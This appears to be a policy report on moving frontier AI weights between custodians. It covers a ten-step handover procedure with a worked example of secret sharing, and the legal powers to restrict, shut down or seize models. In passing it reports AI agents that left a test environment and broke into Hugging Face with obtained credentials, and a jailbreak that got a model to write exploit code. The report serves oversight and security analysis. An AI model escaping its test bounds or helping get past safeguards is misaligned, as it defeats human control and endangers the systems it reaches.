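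Reassuring statements may also be narrower than they sound. Hugging Face found no unauthorised changes in the software it distributes, but the agents had obtained permission to make them. Dubach points out that finding no bulk copying in the logs does not prove that nothing left the company. A developer that reported "no evidence" of stolen weights would likewise need to explain which exits it had monitored, for what period, and whether the intruder could have altered the records.

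Hugging Face's description of the damage is still largely uncorroborated, because the METR and Redwood investigation did not cover it. OpenAI's report gives it some independent support, since the two companies found the same credentials and the same outside account despite having different records and interests.

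## How could a model be handed to another party, step by step?

Nobody appears to have published a tested procedure for handing a frontier model from one party to another under independent supervision. The closest examples each cover only part of the process. OpenAI locked down its research model in July 2026 but kept it. Thiergart and colleagues describe how a developer could move weights between its own sites. OPAQUE, a confidential computing company, has released software that lets a developer decide when a customer's machines may decrypt a model, but the developer keeps its original. A full handover would have to combine such pieces with methods from other fields. It would also need a way to show that the sender has no usable copy left, which none of these examples includes.

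### Moving the files, the keys or the facility

The most obvious way to transfer a model is to move the files. The sender copies the encrypted weights to the recipient's data centre, the recipient gets the key, and the sender deletes its own copies. The recipient ends up with the model on machines that it chose and controls. But moving the weights creates a new opportunity for theft, and for a time both sides have a copy.

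The parties can instead leave the encrypted files where they are and move only the keys. This is much faster, because a typical key is 32 bytes long. It works well when the recipient or a storage company already holds an encrypted backup of the model. But a key is as easy to copy as any other file, so the sender may still have a copy afterwards. The recipient has to re-encrypt the files under a new key that the sender has never seen, and destroy the old encrypted versions.

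The recipient can also take over the facility where the files are stored, so nobody has to make or transport another copy. The recipient's staff replace the sender's, but the recipient inherits everything the sender installed, including forgotten accounts and possibly backdoors. It would have to replace every credential, and in OpenAI's case a single service stored 956 secrets. Many developers also rent their data centres or run several models in the same building. This kind of transfer is most practical for a site that holds little besides the model, such as the government-owned facilities that Nevo proposes.

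In an emergency, the parties could hand over the keys first and move the files later. If the supervisor took control of the keys within an hour and staff shut down the servers that already held decrypted weights, the sender could not easily restart the model during the weeks it might take to prepare the new site.

### Ten steps for moving the files

The table shows a possible procedure for moving the files. This procedure includes most of what the other two forms need. Some steps are established practice, some come from proposals, and others are inferences. The supervisor works from hashes, logs, seals and signed reports, so it never has to see the weights.

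| Step | Basis | What the supervisor sees |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Freeze all use of the model | Ordinary incident response, and OpenAI's lockdown in July 2026 | Lists of stopped jobs, refused requests, the servers' power use |
| 2. List every copy | RAND's advice to centralise copies; the outside check is an inference | The list, storage records, contracts with cloud companies |
| 3. Hash and sign the files | Established practice for publishing models | The hashes and the signature |
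| 4. Encrypt the files for the recipient | Established practice | A hash of the encrypted package |
| 5. Carry the package on physical media | Proposed by Thiergart and colleagues for moves within one organisation | Seal numbers, the couriers' log, the same hash on arrival |
| 6. Check the recipient's hardware by attestation | Commercial technology that does not yet meet the SL5 draft's requirements | Signed reports from the chips |
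| 7. Release the key | Established key management and early products | Who approved the release and which machine received the key |
| 8. Test that the model behaves identically | Inference from research on checking a model's answers | Test scores |
| 9. Remove the sender's copies | Established practice for known copies; no reliable method for unknown ones | Destruction records, logs, interviews |
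| 10. Sign the record | Chain-of-custody practice for evidence | The whole record |

The sender deletes its last copy only after the test, because a faulty transfer could otherwise leave no working version. Having two copies in the meantime adds risk. To limit this risk, the sender can delete all but one encrypted copy before the drives leave and give up sole control of that copy's key, so that it cannot use the backup alone.

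### Freezing the model and counting the copies

To freeze the model, the developer stops training, research and customer use, and withdraws permission to read the files. It also has to switch off automatic backups, which would otherwise create new copies while people are still counting the old ones. A developer with enough warning would move customers to another model before the freeze.

The supervisor could check the freeze partly through electricity meters, since servers running a large model draw much more power than idle ones. This evidence doesn't depend on the developer's logs. But a meter can't show which model is running, so the method works best on servers used for nothing else.

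The list of copies needs an independent check because a developer can overlook a version of the model, as OpenAI did in July. The supervisor can compare the list with records that the developer made for other purposes, such as storage invoices, backup schedules and logs of large transfers. If the developer's policy is to keep weekly backups for 90 days, the list should include 12 or 13 of them. If it includes only nine, the developer needs to explain why.

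The parties also have to agree in advance which related models the transfer covers. A version fine-tuned for one customer contains most of what the original learned. A small model distilled from the original contains none of its weights but may still have its dangerous abilities.

### Hashing, encrypting and transporting the package

A common format already exists for identifying a model's files. The publisher lists each file with its hash and signs the list, according to OpenSSF (2025), a foundation for open-source software security. The list can cover weights, configuration files, datasets and the tokenizer, which splits text into tokens. The signature is a separate file, so signing does not alter the model. The chip maker NVIDIA uses this format to sign the models it hosts in its catalogue.

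A valid signature shows that nobody has changed the files since the sender signed them, but a dishonest sender could have signed a weaker model and kept the real one. The supervisor therefore needs to compare the files' hash with an earlier one, ideally one that outside testers recorded when they evaluated the model. The supervisor should also run its own hashing program, because the sender could have altered the one on the sender's machines.

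The sender next encrypts the files under a new key. RAND's *Securing the AI Lifecycle* recommends encrypting weights in storage and in transit. Encryption changes the files' contents, so the encrypted package has a different hash from the original. The supervisor records both hashes. The original hash identifies the model, and the package's hash lets couriers confirm that they are carrying the right data without decrypting it.

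The package then travels on physical media, as Thiergart and colleagues require for large transfers between weight enclaves. They call for "appropriate physical safeguards" but don't specify them or discuss transfers to another organisation. Their reasoning still applies to such a transfer, because a network connection fast enough for the handover would also be fast enough for a thief to steal the weights.

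The complete delivery could be much larger than the two-terabyte model, because checkpoints that allow training to resume also store the training program's working numbers. Twenty checkpoints of 12 terabytes each would fill 240 terabytes. Copying that much at one gigabit per second would take about 22 days, but couriers could carry it on twelve 20-terabyte drives.

The couriers should come from different organisations and use numbered seals that show tampering. The decryption key stays behind until the encrypted drives have arrived. If the drives disappear on the way, a thief has only encrypted data and no key, and the sender can prepare a new package under a different key.

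### Releasing the key only to approved hardware

Before anyone releases the key, the recipient has to show that its machines are what it claims. NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model* describes one way to divide the work. In this scheme, the model's owner decides which hardware and software may receive the key. A key-release authority keeps the approved measurements and records each release. The platform operator supplies the machines, storage and network, but doesn't see the decrypted weights or the keys. In a handover, the supervisor could run or oversee the key-release authority. NVIDIA designed the scheme for commercial customers, so this use of it is an inference.

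OPAQUE's Weight Custody Manifest turns a similar idea into an open standard. According to Pogorelec (2026), in *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware*, OPAQUE released it as a developer preview with a specification, a software toolkit and 91 test cases. It is meant for developers whose customers insist on running a model on machines they control, including clouds that keep data within one country. The exchange works as follows:

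1. The protected program on the customer's machine asks a key broker for a challenge that it can use only once.
2. The machine's processor, and the AI chip where the developer requires it, produce signed evidence. This evidence ties together the challenge, a measurement of the running program and a temporary encryption key.
3. The broker checks the signatures and certificates, including whether anyone has revoked them, and confirms that the evidence is fresh.
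4. If everything meets the developer's conditions, the broker encrypts the weight key so that only that program can open it. Otherwise it sends no key.

The one-time challenge stops the customer from reusing evidence from before someone altered the machine. The temporary key stops anyone who intercepts the broker's reply from reading the weight key.

OPAQUE says it ran this exchange on an NVIDIA H100 chip and on AMD and Intel servers in two commercial clouds. Outsiders cannot repeat that test with the public demonstration, which runs both sides in one ordinary program with synthetic evidence and a placeholder key. The 91 test cases cover the protocol's logic but not the cryptographic verification of the AI chip. Pogorelec concludes that a builder has to test the hardware separately, on the machine it plans to use.

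Like any attestation, the proof is worthless if an attacker has extracted the chip's secret key. Pogorelec notes that researchers have documented physical attacks on confidential computing chips and that OPAQUE does not claim to have solved the problem. The risk is especially relevant to a handover because the recipient has the chips in its own building and could spend as long as it likes attacking them.

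The Weight Custody Manifest also lets the original developer withdraw access if the agreed conditions change. This is useful when a company lends a model to a customer, but in a transfer of custody, a sender that kept this power would still decide who may use the model. The supervisor therefore has to confirm that the sender can no longer set the release conditions or operate the broker.

### Splitting the key among several people

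A person who holds the whole key can be bribed, coerced or unavailable. Thiergart and colleagues suggest enforcing dual authorisation with cryptographic split knowledge. The simplest version gives each of two people half the key, as in the engineer's checkpoint example. The drawbacks are that each person knows half the key, and that nobody can open the files if either person loses their half.

Threshold secret sharing avoids both problems. It splits a key into shares so that any group of a chosen size can rebuild the key, while a smaller group learns nothing about it. The cryptographer Adi Shamir published the standard method in 1979.

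Suppose the secret is the number 7 and any three of five people should be able to recover it. All the arithmetic is modulo 17, which means keeping only the remainder after division by 17. A computer picks two random numbers, here 3 and 2, and forms the polynomial:

*f*(*x*) = 7 + 3*x* + 2*x*² (mod 17)

At *x* = 0, the polynomial gives the secret. Each person receives its value at a different point.

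| Person (*x*) | 7 + 3*x* + 2*x*² | Share (remainder after division by 17) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 12 |
| 2 | 21 | 4 |
| 3 | 34 | 0 |
| 4 | 51 | 0 |
| 5 | 72 | 4 |

Three points are enough to determine a polynomial of this type, just as two points determine a straight line. A standard formula, called Lagrange interpolation, then gives its value at zero. For the first three people, the formula is:

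secret = 3 × 12 − 3 × 4 + 1 × 0 = 24, which leaves 7

The last three people use different multipliers and get the same result:

secret = 10 × 0 − 15 × 0 + 6 × 4 = 24, which leaves 7

If the first two people meet without a third, they know only the shares 12 and 4. A third share of 0 would make the secret 7, a share of 1 would make it 8, and so on through all 17 possibilities. Each possible secret is equally likely, so the two people learn nothing about the real one. A real key is split the same way, with much larger numbers.

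The sender, the recipient, the supervisor and two outside trustees could each hold a share of the key. The sender and the recipient could not rebuild the key by themselves, and the files would remain accessible if any two holders lost their shares.

Splitting the key no longer protects it once three people combine their shares, because anyone who sees the rebuilt key can keep it. They should therefore combine the shares inside protected hardware that passes the key directly to the recipient's approved chips. The key has to be created and split inside such hardware for the same reason. Someone who gives a false share can also make the rebuilt key wrong. If the first person reported 13 instead of 12, the formula would give 10. The others would notice when the files failed to open, but they could not tell from the basic scheme who had lied.

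Organisations that manage important cryptographic keys already bring the key holders together in formal ceremonies. ICANN, which coordinates the internet's naming system, regularly holds them for the key at the top of that system. Staff can use the hardware that stores the key only after several trusted volunteers take part. Everyone follows a written script while cameras record the event and witnesses note any departure from the script. A model handover could copy the script, the witnesses and the rehearsals.

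The comparison with weights is weaker after the ceremony. ICANN's key was created in special hardware and does not leave it in readable form. A model's weights may have spent months on thousands of machines before anyone planned a handover, and the recipient's chips must decrypt them to run the model. ICANN could also replace a compromised key, but replacing a stolen model would not disable the stolen copy.

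### Testing that the recipient has the same model

Matching hashes prove that the recipient has the right files. The model may still behave differently if the recipient uses other chips, a different program or less precise numbers, so the parties also have to run it.

Before the freeze, the sender could record the model's answers to a set of questions and the random seeds used. The recipient would then run the same questions with the same seeds. Even if the transfer succeeded, the answers might not match word for word because of rounding. At the 2% rate found in the experiments on detecting hidden weights, rounding could change about ten tokens in a 500-token answer. Once one token changes, the rest of the answer may change too.

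A more reliable test is to check the recorded answers token by token with the recipient's model, as in those experiments. If that model gives many of the tokens a low probability, that would suggest a different model or a faulty installation. Nobody appears to have tried this for a handover.

The supervisor should choose the questions after the sender has committed to the hashes. Otherwise, a dishonest sender could prepare a substitute model that does well only on the questions the sender expects. Some questions should test whether the model still refuses harmful requests. If the correct answers would be dangerous, as with tests on biological weapons, the supervisor can see the scores without reading the answers.

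### What has to move besides the weights

A recipient that gets only the weights may be unable to run the model, or may run it without the protections that the sender relied on. The delivery therefore needs several other parts:

- the code that runs the model, with its exact version and settings;
- the safeguards outside the model, such as programs that screen requests and answers, and the rules for monitoring users;
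- the checkpoints and fine-tuned versions;
- the test records, including dangerous abilities, known jailbreaks and past incidents.

The sender may use the same code and safeguards for its other models, so it will usually keep a copy. If the recipient doesn't need the checkpoints, the sender has to destroy them along with the weights, because it could resume training from one and produce a similar model. The test records also need strong protection, since a list of working jailbreaks would help an attacker.

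The recipient's purpose determines how much it should get. An institution that stores a model for investigators needs the code and the test records but has no reason to resume training. A company that takes over a public service needs all the safeguards and probably some of the staff who maintain them.

Software escrow is a long-established way to prepare such a package in advance. A supplier deposits its source code and instructions with a neutral agent, and a contract states when the agent must release them to a customer, for example if the supplier goes bankrupt. Some agents try to build the program from the deposit, because an untested deposit may be incomplete. An AI developer could deposit the code, safeguards and documentation for each model and update them with every release.

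Escrow suits the weights less well. It is meant to keep software available, so it adds a copy and lets the supplier keep the original, whereas handing over a dangerous model should reduce the number of copies. An ordinary escrow company is also unlikely to withstand an attack by a state. The developer could avoid creating another target by giving the escrow agent only a share of the decryption key.

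### Proving that the sender has kept nothing

Deletion is the hardest step because the supervisor has to establish that no copy of the model remains. It can check each listed drive's serial number and watch workers shred the drive, but this would not reveal a copy on an unlisted drive.

Destroying an encryption key makes every copy encrypted under that key unreadable at once, even backups that nobody can locate. This works only if the sender encrypted every copy under that key and no copy of the key survives. A checkpoint encrypted under an older key would remain readable, as would an unencrypted file that a researcher saved to a laptop before the rules changed. Servers running the model also have to be shut down, because they hold decrypted weights in memory.

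Searching the sender's storage is unlikely to establish whether the sender kept a copy. If a hidden copy is on one of 10,000 drives, a supervisor that inspects 500 at random has a 5% chance of picking the right one. Even then, it might not recognise the copy, since well-encrypted data looks random.

The supervisor can check that a machine it knows about no longer holds the weights. It fills the machine's entire storage with random data and then requests pieces of it. If the machine returns the correct data, it has no room left for the weights. But the sender could have copied the weights to a different machine beforehand.

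Much of the useful evidence has to come from before the handover. If the sender kept the model behind an egress limit of 100 kilobits per second for the whole year it existed, no more than about 394 gigabytes could have left through that connection. That is about a fifth of the two-terabyte model, and too little even for a version compressed to one terabyte. The supervisor would still have to rule out other routes, including drives carried out of the building. A developer that ran the model in ordinary data centres with fast connections can't offer this kind of evidence.

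Nuclear inspectors face a similar problem when they check that a country has not diverted material for weapons. They compare the amount that should be present with the amount they measure:

unaccounted material = opening stock + receipts − shipments − measured stock

A plant that starts with 100 kilograms, receives 20 and ships 30 should have 90 left. If inspectors measure 89.6, they have to decide whether measurement error could explain the 0.4-kilogram difference. Seals and cameras help them detect whether anyone has moved material between visits.

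The equation does not work for weights, because a thief who copies a file leaves the original in place. The International Atomic Energy Agency can tolerate small discrepancies in plutonium because it uses eight kilograms as the approximate amount from which someone could make a bomb. A single missed copy of the weights, however, gives a thief the whole model.

Material accounting works for the equipment that stores weights. If a developer bought 10,000 drives, has 9,600 in service and can prove that it destroyed 390, ten are missing, and any of them could hold a copy of the model. Seals and cameras can also protect the room that holds the sender's last encrypted copy. This approach would be expensive in a large data centre, and it does not cover storage that an employee bought privately or rented from a cloud company.

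Supervisors would also need agreed methods for inspecting AI companies. In a survey by Gekker and colleagues, experts ranked developing assessment and auditing protocols for these companies seventh in importance among AI security priorities. Until these protocols exist, each supervisor would have to negotiate its own access to logs, staff and suppliers.

The final record should therefore describe exactly what the supervisor checked. Evidence can support the claim that the sender destroyed all 43 listed copies and that searches of specific systems found no others, but it usually can't support the claim that no copies remain. The record includes the hashes, the attestation reports, the approvals and any gaps in the evidence, and the sender, the recipient and the supervisor each sign it. They should each keep a copy so that none of them can secretly change it later.

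If the supervisor can't rule out a hidden copy, the parties can agree to later inspections and continued monitoring of the sender's large data transfers and computing use. If investigators find a suspicious file, checking its hash would identify only an exact copy, so they might also have to compare the weights themselves or the models' outputs.

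## Who has the legal power to take a model out of its developer's hands?

A handover requires either the developer's cooperation or somebody with the power to compel it. Neither the United States nor the European Union appears to have a law designed for taking custody of a model from its developer. Governments have other powers over models, but reports often fail to distinguish between four of them.

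| Power | Legal basis | Who holds it | Use so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop a release | EU AI Act; no general US law | European Commission; US officials can only ask | OpenAI delayed GPT-5.6 at the US government's request |
| Restrict who may use a model | Export Control Reform Act of 2018 | US Commerce Department | Against Anthropic in June 2026 |
| Order a shutdown | EU AI Act; in the US, court orders and a proposed law | European Commission; US courts | No known case against a frontier developer |
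| Take possession of the weights | No law designed for it; seizure in narrow cases | Courts, or the president if Congress agrees | No known case; the Pentagon threatened a related step in February 2026 |

Only the last power changes custody. Under the other three, the developer keeps the files and the keys.

### The order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to a small group of organisations that used it to defend computer systems. Both use the same underlying model, but Fable has much stronger safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), researchers at Amazon then found a way around those safeguards. They got Fable to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. The government learned of their report.

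At 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. According to Bloomberg's *Howard Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*, the letter required the company to obtain a licence before giving either model to a foreign national anywhere, and threatened criminal and civil penalties. The rule also covered foreigners inside the US, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. The law firm HSF Kramer reports that the company had 90 minutes to comply. That was too little time to check its users' nationality, so Anthropic switched both models off for everyone.

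Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models*, an analysis by the law firm Mayer Brown, identifies two legal grounds in the letter. The Export Control Reform Act lets the department impose interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. A separate regulation lets the department tell a particular company that it needs a licence, if there is an unacceptable risk that military intelligence services in countries such as China or Russia will obtain the item.

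Mayer Brown considers the department's use of these rules new in three respects:

- It treated a model itself as controlled technology. A January 2025 rule, which the administration had decided not to enforce, covered only model weights.
- It treated use over the internet as an export. In opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, the department had told companies that remote access to software was not an export if no technology or source code changed hands.
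- It applied the rule on military intelligence, which concerns particular countries, to every foreigner in the world.

The government's position looks weakest on remote access, because it contradicts the department's own published opinions. Congress was also considering a bill to extend export controls to remote access. This is only modest evidence that existing law does not cover it, since legislators sometimes confirm a power that an agency already has. *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent* (Hoefer, 2026) points out that Congress and the agencies built these rules around the transfer of an identifiable item. It is therefore hard to say what has been exported when a customer in Canada queries a model in Virginia.

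### Anthropic's objection and the experts' letter

Anthropic obeyed the order but disputed the reason for it. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) argued that a narrow way around the safeguards did not justify recalling a product that hundreds of millions of people could use. No developer can make a model completely resistant to such tricks, so the same standard would stop nearly all new releases. Anthropic later reported that all eight other models it tested, including its small Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit code. The company had an interest in that result, but competitors and officials could easily repeat the test.

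Anthropic accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, provided that a statute sets out a transparent and fair process based on technical facts.

More than 30 outside experts from industry and universities also protested the order in a letter, which Kelley (2026) reported on 16 June in *Industry and academia call on administration to free Anthropic’s AI model*. They argued that the order hurt the US in international competition and deprived defenders of a tool for finding and repairing flaws in their networks. The letter had at least 100 signatories by 27 June, according to Combs, in *OpenAI acquiesces to White House worries about GPT 5.6*. The argument about defenders applies best to Mythos 5, which trusted organisations were already using to find and repair such flaws.

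The government's reasons remain partly unknown. Hoefer mentions a single-source report that officials feared a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. Anthropic says nobody raised this with the company. If the report were true, the worldwide order would be easier to understand, but the order would still be broader than the threat.

### How access came back

On 26 June, Lutnick exempted certain trusted partners, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign staff from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. The department lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

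In the meantime, Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests. It blocks the technique from the Amazon report more than 99% of the time but also stops harmless programming work more often. The company promised to give officials earlier access to important new models, tell them quickly about serious jailbreaks, and set aside computing power for government research. Some of this continued existing cooperation. According to Bove (2026), Lutnick wrote that the two sides had worked to ensure Fable's "alignment" with US interests.

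Anthropic negotiated instead of suing, but one of its customers sued. Legion, a legal technology company with staff in Canada, asked a federal court to cancel the order, arguing that the department had exceeded its authority. The government lifted the controls within days, so the courts may never decide whether it had. Such cases are hard to win because Congress exempted most export control decisions from the statute that ordinarily governs judicial review of agencies.

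### Why the order left custody where it was

During the 18 days of restrictions, the weights stayed on machines that Anthropic owned or rented, and Anthropic kept the keys. It lost part of its authority over the model's use, but could still have served Americans if it had been able to identify them. It could also still change the safeguards, and did. The government received no files, and nobody had to count or delete copies.

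An order like this protects against some misuse of the developer's service, but it does nothing to stop theft, because a thief would ignore the licence requirement. It could also hinder a handover, since a new custodian would have needed a licence before even one foreign engineer on its team could access the model. Shutting out the developer's foreign employees could remove people who guard the weights or investigate the fault, so an emergency order should exempt them from the start.

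### The GPT-5.6 preview and the unpublished framework

On 26 June, the day of the first exemption, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. It had planned a general release, but officials asked it to start with a limited one. OpenAI called the limited release a short-term step and cited no legal order. On 8 July, Axios reported that the administration had cleared a broad launch, according to *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the Center for American Progress.

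OpenAI linked the preview to an executive order that President Trump signed on 2 June. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), directs several agencies to design a voluntary framework for reviewing models. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models count as "covered frontier models", using a classified test of their hacking ability. A developer can then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing such a model to other trusted partners. The order expressly rules out using these provisions to create mandatory licensing or approval, and the White House has maintained that participation is voluntary.

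The administration reportedly completed the framework in early August, but it was still unpublished on 13 October, according to *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026). Outsiders therefore could not tell which models it covered, who had access to it, or whether it prevented developers from sharing models with other governments. The last point would matter for any plan to involve a foreign or international body in a transfer.

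Critics from different political camps call the arrangement licensing in disguise. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank where Conner works, argues that no developer could treat a government request as optional after what happened to Anthropic. *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the centre-right Foundation for American Innovation, reaches a similar conclusion. The two cases came only two weeks apart, which supports this reading. But there is no public evidence that officials threatened OpenAI, and a company may have its own reasons to cooperate with a government that is also a customer.

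Just Security argues that a compulsory permit system would need authority from Congress, and that courts would quickly stop one without it. Under the voluntary scheme, a developer could legally refuse to take part, although it might face an export order the following week. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the scheme has gaps if major developers stay out, and warns that collecting sensitive model details in federal systems could attract attackers.

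### What the European Commission can order

The EU's AI Act, unlike US export law, contains powers written specifically for general-purpose models. The Commission's AI Office enforces them, and the Act set 2 August 2026 as the starting date. The office can take three main steps:

1. It requests documents and information from the developer.
2. If these are insufficient, or if it suspects a serious risk across the EU, it evaluates the model. It can demand access through a programming interface or other technical means, including source code.
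3. It requires the developer to reduce the risk, restrict the model's availability, withdraw it or recall it.

A developer that refuses risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €50 billion, the maximum would be €1.5 billion.

These powers cover two of the four in the table, stopping a release and ending a model's use, but only in the EU market. They do not include taking the weights. The Act defines the recall of an AI system as returning it to its provider or disabling its use, so a recall would leave the model with the developer. Access for an evaluation might let officials examine a model closely, but the developer would still hold it.

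There appears to be no public case of the Commission ordering a model's withdrawal, but national authorities have used privacy law to similar effect. In March 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data, and the company blocked ChatGPT in Italy for about four weeks while users elsewhere kept access.

### The proposed federal shutdown power

In July 2026, a Democrat and a Republican in the US House of Representatives introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), which would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order an emergency shutdown of an AI model. It would apply to companies that earn at least $500 million a year from AI systems whose development used more than $100 million worth of computing. These companies would have to maintain the technical ability to stop a model from answering, cut off users and shut it down.

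The secretary could issue an order after determining that one of these incidents had occurred:

- interference with a lawful instruction to shut the system down;
- unintended behaviour that killed at least ten people or caused at least $100 million in damage;
- concealment by the system of its abilities or actions from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism;
- a loss of control, which includes an AI system that gains unauthorised access to its own weights.

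The order would have to be proportionate, so officials might first require a developer to restrict one capability. The developer would have to carry out the order, preserve the weights and operating records, and confirm that it had complied. Inspectors could then check on site. According to Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act*, the department would have no direct access to the developer's servers, so the bill would leave custody with the developer.

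A company would have 48 hours to ask the secretary to reconsider, but the order would stay in force. The secretary would have five days to answer, and silence would count as a refusal, so a company might wait a week after the order for its first answer. It could also go to a federal appeals court. Disobeying an order could cost $20 million a day, so a company with $500 million in annual revenue would owe a full year's revenue after 25 days.

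The bill has two gaps. Its list of triggers omits theft by people, so the power would not apply if a foreign intelligence service copied the weights. Its definitions also exclude incidents during structured testing. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test, but they had left the test environment. Lawyers could argue for days about whether the exclusion applied, and the agents could keep operating in the meantime.

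Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026) reports concerns that the bill was a hasty reaction to that incident. The dates don't fit that explanation well, because the printed draft is from 13 July, three days before Hugging Face disclosed the break-in. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, makes a stronger objection. He doubts that the government could act fast enough, and expects companies to do no more than a mandatory minimum requires.

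The bill's requirement that companies build a working shutdown capability partly addresses the worry about speed. In July, OpenAI took more than five hours after an alert to begin stopping its tests. A capability that staff had rehearsed would have helped, whether a manager or a minister made the decision. Thierer's concern about officials misusing the power is harder to address, because the company would have to obey before a court had reviewed the evidence.

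### The Defense Production Act

The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the president require companies to prioritise contracts needed for national defence. In February 2026, the Pentagon threatened to use it against Anthropic, which wanted to keep its models out of autonomous weapons and the mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon said it had no interest in either use but insisted on access for every lawful purpose. Copp and Duncan's *Hegseth threatens to force AI firm to share tech, escalating Anthropic standoff* reports a defence official's warning that the Act would compel the company "regardless of if they want to or not".

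The threat does not appear to have led to an order. Business Today's *Trump vs Anthropic* reports that Anthropic refused the demand and that Trump directed federal agencies to stop using its products. The Pentagon also designated the company a supply-chain risk, which led to litigation.

The government had used the Act on AI developers before, but in a milder way. A 2023 order by President Biden relied on it to require companies to share safety test results, and Trump repealed the order in January 2025. AP's *What to know about Defense Protection Act and the Pentagon’s Anthropic ultimatum* (2026) quotes Joel Dodge, an industrial policy specialist, as saying that no government had used the Act to force a company to make a product the company considered unsafe or to dictate a company's terms of service.

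Business Today reports that the Act does not typically permit seizure, which fits the present law better than Copp and Duncan's description of it as a way for the government to gain control of companies and their products. The original Act let the president requisition property, but Congress allowed that part to expire in 1953. The remaining parts mostly concern making companies supply things.

If a court accepted that the government could order a copy of a model under a priority contract, both the developer and the government would hold the model. The Pentagon also wanted fewer limits on how it could use the model, which is a very different aim from containing a dangerous model.

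### Seizure with compensation

The Fifth Amendment to the US Constitution allows the government to take private property for public use if it pays just compensation. Weights probably qualify as property, because the Supreme Court held in 1984 that trade secrets can be property. But the president needs authority from Congress to seize them. In 1952, the Court ruled that President Truman could not seize the country's steel mills on his own authority, even though a strike threatened supplies during the Korean War.

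No existing statute clearly authorises the compulsory purchase of a frontier model. Such a statute would have to cover checkpoints and fine-tuned versions as well as the main file, and forbid the developer to keep copies.

Compensation normally equals the model's market value, which could far exceed the hundreds of millions of dollars that training costs. Investors had valued Anthropic at more than $900 billion by June 2026, according to Bloomberg, and much of that value depended on its best models. The government might argue that a model too dangerous to sell has little market value. The developer would answer that the government itself had made the model unsaleable, and their dispute could last in court for years after the transfer.

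Some proposals would give the state a larger role without having it seize models. In *Eight Ways the President Can Secure U.S. AI Companies*, Feldman, Xiao and Dagher (2026) argue that Washington must treat the security of AI developers as its own responsibility instead of a private business decision. The government could do that by helping developers guard the weights where they are.

### What courts can already order

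Courts can reach model files through several older procedures, each with a narrow purpose.

A search warrant, which requires probable cause, can authorise investigators to take or copy files as evidence of a crime. It would not normally stop the developer from using its own copies.

The Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 comes closest to providing the neutral custody that a handover needs. If someone steals a trade secret, its owner can ask a federal court to seize the material without warning the other side. The court then holds it, must keep any storage device off the internet until a hearing unless both parties agree otherwise, and can appoint a technical expert to find and isolate the stolen information. A developer could use this procedure to recover weights from a former employee, but nobody could use it to take a model from the developer that owns it. Court storage is also poorly suited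 to protecting weights from a foreign state.

US regulators can also go beyond fines and make companies destroy models. In a 2021 settlement over deceptive practices, the Federal Trade Commission required Everalbum, a photo storage company, to delete facial recognition models that it had built with users' pictures. However, those models were neither frontier models nor a danger to national security.

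### Constitutional objections

The most serious objection to the US measures is that Congress never clearly authorised officials to control the use of AI models, and the Supreme Court expects clear authority for decisions of great economic and political importance. Defenders of the June order can point to a statute that covers emerging technologies in broad terms, and to judges' usual reluctance to second-guess the president on national security. That defence is reasonable for preventing a foreign army from obtaining weights, but much weaker for cutting off every foreign customer of an online service.

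A second dispute concerns freedom of speech. The First Amendment makes it very hard for the government to require permission before publication, and people use AI models to write, argue and do research. John Coleman of the free-speech group FIRE told Combs that a few people could come to control a powerful expressive technology without democratic accountability. In the 1990s, programmers used similar arguments against export controls on encryption. A federal appeals panel accepted that source code was speech, but the full court later withdrew the opinion.

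The case for protecting weights as speech is weaker than the case for protecting source code. Programmers read and write code to explain ideas to each other, whereas a model's weights may be a trillion numbers that nobody reads. A law that restricts what a model can do, regardless of the opinions it expresses, would therefore have a fair chance of surviving a free-speech challenge. Courts would be more likely to strike it down if it let officials approve releases in secret, because officials could make approval depend on a model's political answers and outsiders might never find out.

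Companies can also object to the procedure. Anthropic received 90 minutes' notice and no detailed reasons. Courts often let the government act first in a real emergency, but expect a prompt hearing afterwards. The kill switch bill at least sets deadlines for an appeal. A seizure would need stronger procedural protections than a temporary suspension, because a developer that has surrendered its weights and deleted its copies cannot resume business if it wins.

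### What happens to the weights if a developer goes bankrupt

A developer can also lose its weights if it goes bankrupt. Under US law, almost everything a bankrupt company owns goes into an estate that is available to pay its creditors. A court can approve the sale of these assets free of earlier debts and claims. Morgan Lewis' *Bankruptcy Issues Raised by Generative AI* (2026) finds virtually no cases that show how courts would treat AI assets. The 2025 bankruptcy of Builder.ai, an AI company, provided little guidance because the case was mainly about alleged fraud.

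The buyer might not get a working model. Developers often license software, data and patents from other companies, and many of those licences cannot pass to a new owner without the licensor's consent. It is also unclear how much of an AI system counts as intellectual property. These problems lower the price and could delay a sale, and somebody has to pay to guard the files in the meantime.

Bankruptcy law mainly protects creditors and has few rules about whether a buyer is safe. Suppose one bidder offers $2 billion but has only basic security, and another offers $1.5 billion and could withstand an attack by a criminal syndicate. The person managing the sale would normally have to prefer the higher bid. Export controls and the government's review of foreign investment could stop a foreign buyer, but a careless American buyer would face neither. Because copying costs almost nothing, the estate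 might earn more by licensing the same weights to five companies than by selling them to one.

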